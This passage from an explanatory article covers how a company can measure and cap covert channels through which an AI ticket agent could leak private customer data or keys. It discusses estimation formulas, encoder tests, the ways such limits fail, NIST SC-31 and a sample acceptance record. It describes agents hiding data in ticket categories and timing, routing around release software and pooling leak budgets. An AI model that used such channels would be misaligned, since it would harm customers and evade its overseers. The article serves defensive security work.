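0.6 × log2(0.3/0.25) + 0.4 × log2(0.2/0.25) = 0.0290 bit per ticket

Estimates from small samples tend to be too high. Even with a closed channel, chance makes some combinations a little more common than others, and the formula counts any imbalance as information. Metere therefore applies the Miller-Madow correction, which subtracts the average size of this error:

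(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N ln 2)

Here *r* is the number of different values sent, *c* is the number of different values reported, and *N* is the number of pairs. For the 400 tickets, the correction is 0.0018 bit, which leaves 0.0272 bit per ticket. At one ticket a minute, that is 39 bits a day through a channel that should carry none.

Metere reports zero if the corrected figure is negative, so a short test can miss a small leak. If the company had sent only 20 tickets and got the same proportions, the correction would have been 0.036 bit, which is more than the estimate, and the reported leak would have been zero.

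Tailor notes that detecting an advantage half as large takes about four times as many samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on chance variation, gives rough sample sizes. In a test of about 920 random bits, a decoder that is only guessing will score at least five percentage points above chance at most one time in 100. To get the same limit for scores at least one point above chance, the company would need about 23,000 bits, or 16 days of tickets.

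The company should also run the encoder with the countermeasure switched off. If the decoder still recovers nothing, the encoder doesn't work, so recovering nothing with the countermeasure on isn't evidence that the countermeasure works.

### Misleading measures of success

A simpler method uses only the decoder's accuracy *a*, the share of bits it gets right, to calculate the capacity as 1 − H(a). Metere rejects this method because it indicates a small leak even when a channel is closed. Suppose the defence removes every trace of the signal and the decoder always outputs 0. If 520 of 1,000 random bits happen to be 0, the decoder is right 52% of the time, and the formula gives 0.0012 bit. It would give the same figure for 48%, so chance deviations above and below 50% do not cancel out. The mutual information is exactly zero, because a decoder that always gives the same answer reveals nothing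 about what the encoder sent.

Even after the correction, the estimate for a closed channel will come out slightly above zero in about a third of tests if the decoder guesses at random instead of repeating one answer. A tiny positive result is therefore a reason to run a longer test.

Estimating a leak from the decoder's accuracy can also understate it. With random delays of 0 to 59 seconds, each ticket carried 0.5 bit, but a decoder that guesses at random when it is unsure is right only 75% of the time. The accuracy formula converts that 75% to 0.19 bit. The mutual information between the bits sent and the decoder's answers is also 0.19 bit, because the answers don't show which ones were guesses. The tester should let the decoder answer "unclear" instead of guessing, which brings the estimate back to 0.5 bit.

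Some tests count a message as leaked only if it is recovered exactly. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), an evaluation of defences against covert channels in language models, uses this measure among others, but warns that failing to recover the exact message does not show that nothing leaked. A decoder that gets 127 bits of a 128-bit key right fails by this measure, yet an attacker who knows that one bit is wrong needs at most 128 guesses to find the key.

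Tailor's results show why a tester needs more than one measure. In his strict setting, decoder advantage was 0.0000, but his approximate measure of mutual information reached 0.0636 bit. Both figures can be right because decoder advantage counts only information that improves the decoder's best guess.

Suppose one customer in ten is about to go bankrupt. The agent marks a fifth of all customers, and 40% of the marked ones are about to go bankrupt, compared with 2.5% of the others. The decoder's best guess for every customer is still "not bankrupt", which is right 90% of the time with or without the marks, so its advantage is zero. But the marks carry 0.14 bit per customer, and a lender would treat a 40% risk very differently from a 2.5% risk.

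The 0.0636 bit could also be a sampling error. With eight possible secrets and eight possible messages, an uncorrected estimate from about 550 samples is too high by about 0.064 bit on average. Tailor treats both measures as evidence rather than proof. An operator would need the underlying counts to tell which explanation is right. A real leak of 0.0636 bit per ticket would let the ticket agent send 92 bits a day.

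### Lower bounds from tests, upper bounds from calculation

Like Hu's test of fuzzy time, a test with encoders gives only a lower bound on a channel's capacity, because someone might write a better encoder.

Metere's tests on images show how misleading a lower bound can be. Each colour value in an image is a number from 0 to 255, stored as eight binary digits. A simple attacker hides one bit in the last digit. When the defence rounded each colour to one of 128 levels, this attacker's decoder was right 50.0% of the time, no better than chance. An attacker who used the second-to-last digit still recovered every bit. If Metere had tried only the first attacker, he would have reported a fully open channel as closed. His default setting of 64 levels stops both attackers, but he acknowledges that an attacker who used the third-to-last digit could recover every bit.

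A tester can also let a program search for good encoders. Tailor's program tries many ways of encoding a secret and favours those that leak more without spoiling the agents' work. Its decoder advantage reached only 0.05, but the highest leakage estimate was 2.585 bits, which is log2(6), the capacity of a free choice among six options. Tailor does not claim that a system that withstands this search would resist every attacker. Some of his runs used as few as 15 strategies and 60 training steps, and a determined attacker could try far more.

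Both researchers tested systems they had designed. Nobody seems to have independently replicated Metere's results, and perhaps nobody has replicated Tailor's either. Outsiders could check at least part of the work, because Tailor has published his code and evaluation files, and Metere invites readers to add encoders to his benchmark and rerun it.

To accept a gap in the log, the company needs an upper bound on the covert channel's bandwidth, which it gets by counting the choices that the release software allows. A test can't prove that the bound holds, but it can show that the bound is too low, if an encoder gets more through, or no higher than necessary, if an encoder reaches it. An encoder that uses all eight categories and the empty minutes should reach the calculated limit of 3.17 bits a minute.

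The company can also test the assumption behind the bound by feeding the release software a million tickets with random categories, summaries and hand-over times, and recording every byte of the output and the precise time it appears. Apart from the ticket number and the scheduled minute, the output should contain only eight different tickets. A ninth would reveal a fault, even if nobody had thought of a way to signal with it. The software might still misbehave on an untested input, so someone should also check its code.

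### Signs that a limit has failed

A limit that holds on the day of the test may fail later.

| Failure | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| An unlisted channel | Someone adds a reference code that the agent fills in | More than eight different tickets go out |
| A route around the release software | The agent finds a shared cache or a tool with internet access | The network carries messages that the software never released |
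| A change after release | Another AI system edits tickets that have already passed the checks | The contractor's copy differs from the released one |
| A new model or tool | The agent gains permission to attach files | The model version or list of tools no longer matches the record |
| A budget that resets too often | Each restart of the software refills a weekly budget | The running total exceeds what the budget allows |
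| Agents pooling their budgets | Ten agents may each send the contractor 98 bits a week | Several budgets exist for one receiver |

To find messages that bypassed the release software or changed after it, the company could copy all traffic at the edge of its network and compare a random sample with the software's own records. Tailor gives a formula for this kind of check. If a fraction *f* of the messages is invalid, a sample of *m* messages will include none of the invalid ones with probability (1 − f)^m. A sample of 300 will therefore catch at least one invalid message about 95% of the time if one message in 100 is invalid, but only 3% of the time if one in 10,000 is.

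Tailor also treats a change to the model, tools, policy or verifier as a reason to repeat the tests. A new model would not raise the ticket agent's upper bound, because the release software allows only nine outcomes a minute regardless of the model. But the new model might be better at choosing which facts to send. A new tool could add a channel, so the company would have to redo the matrix and the calculation.

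A single budget for each receiver prevents pooling, but the software also has to keep the running total when it restarts.

An unlisted channel may leave no sign inside the company. The company could add invented customers to its database, each with a distinctive private fact, and watch for outsiders who act on one of these facts. If an outsider did, the company would know that data had leaked, but not how.

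### What NIST asks for

US guidance still includes this kind of analysis. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, has an entry on covert channels called SC-31. It asks an organisation to identify the parts of a system's communications that could serve as covert storage or timing channels, and to estimate their maximum bandwidth. Three enhancements go further:

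- Test some of the identified channels to find out which ones an attacker could exploit.
- Reduce the maximum bandwidth to values that the organisation chooses.
- Measure the bandwidth of some channels in the environment where the system will operate.

NIST explains that a covert channel's bandwidth may differ significantly between the laboratory and operation. For example, there might be no late tickets on a spare computer but many on a busy one.

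Unlike the Orange Book, SC-31 suggests no thresholds. It also has no provision for stating the bandwidth of a channel whose use an audit can't detect, so an operator can't cite it as permission to leave events out of a log. Its three enhancements cover only channels that someone has already identified, so a company could follow them all and still overlook a reference code.

SC-31 is also optional for most organisations. NIST's baselines are its standard sets of safeguards for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and CSF Tools' *SC-31*, an online copy of the entry, lists the control under none of them. NIST considers the analysis worthwhile where information could cross between security domains without authorisation. Its example is a system that holds export-controlled information and connects to outside networks. The ticket agent is similar because it reads private records and writes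 to an outside company.

### An acceptance record for the ticket agent

NIST requires a responsible official to approve a system's security plan before it takes effect, and the organisation to update the plan when the system or its surroundings change. The company could treat its covert channel limit the same way and record the decision on one page. In the example below, the test results are invented, and the customer records contain no passwords or keys.

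| Entry | Ticket agent |
|---|---|
| Receiver | The contractor and anyone it shares tickets with |
| Restrictions | Fixed release times, standard summaries, at most one ticket a minute |
| Upper bound for category and empty minutes | 3.17 bits a minute, or 4,565 bits a day |
| Upper bound for wording, release second, field order and ticket number | 0 bits |
| Missing from the log | Wording and release second |
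| Test results | A million random inputs produced eight different tickets. The best encoder got 3.17 bits a minute through. Encoders for wording and timing got nothing through. |
| Threats covered | Copying the whole database, which would take 480 years |
| Threats not covered | Leaking one fact about one customer, a list of bankrupt customers or 1,000 phone numbers; deleting data; sending harmful but permitted requests; receiving hidden instructions |
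| Accepted by | The manager responsible for customer data |
| Repeat | Every six months, after any incident, and after any change to the model, tools, release software, ticket form, receiver or database contents |

The manager can easily accept the gap in the log, because the missing details carry no bits. Deciding whether to accept the remaining 3.17 bits a minute is harder, because the log shows every category and every empty minute, but an auditor can't tell from them whether the agent is signalling. The manager therefore has to decide whether the company could tolerate the leaks listed as not covered. Another manager might reasonably refuse, since the agent could send the list of bankrupt customers in six hours.

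The manager should be independent of the team that runs the agent, like the accreditor in Gligor's handbook. This is because the team benefits from faster, more detailed tickets and would not bear most of the harm from a leak.

### When the database contains keys

Suppose a developer later adds a 128-bit key to each customer's record, which the customer's software uses to connect to the company's service. The release software hasn't changed, and it would still pass every test. But the agent could now send a key in about 40 minutes, or 35 keys a day. The manager should withdraw the acceptance until the company has dealt with the keys.

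The best remedy is to move the keys somewhere the agent can't read them. NIST describes two ways to do this: taking sensitive information offline and keeping keys in protected hardware. The ticket agent doesn't need a customer's key to report a broken printer, so the company gives up very little. The company also has to make sure keys don't reach the agent by another path, such as an error message.

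If the agent has to read the keys, the company could replace them more often, such as every ten minutes. The agent could then send at most 31.7 bits of a key before it expired, and an attacker would still have to guess about 96. Replacing keys every hour would be too slow, because the agent could send a whole key and leave the attacker 20 minutes to use it. Frequent replacement works for keys that only let someone connect. If a key also encrypts data that an attacker has already copied, the old key will still decrypt that data after the company replaces it.

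The company can also record the agent's remaining choices and every key it looks up. This won't slow a leak, but if the company discovers that one key has leaked, it can see which other keys the agent had read and replace those first. Keeping records matters even more if the contractor can't work with standard summaries and the company lets the agent write its own. The agent could then leak a key in six minutes, mostly through the wording, so the company should at least start keeping the full text of the summaries.
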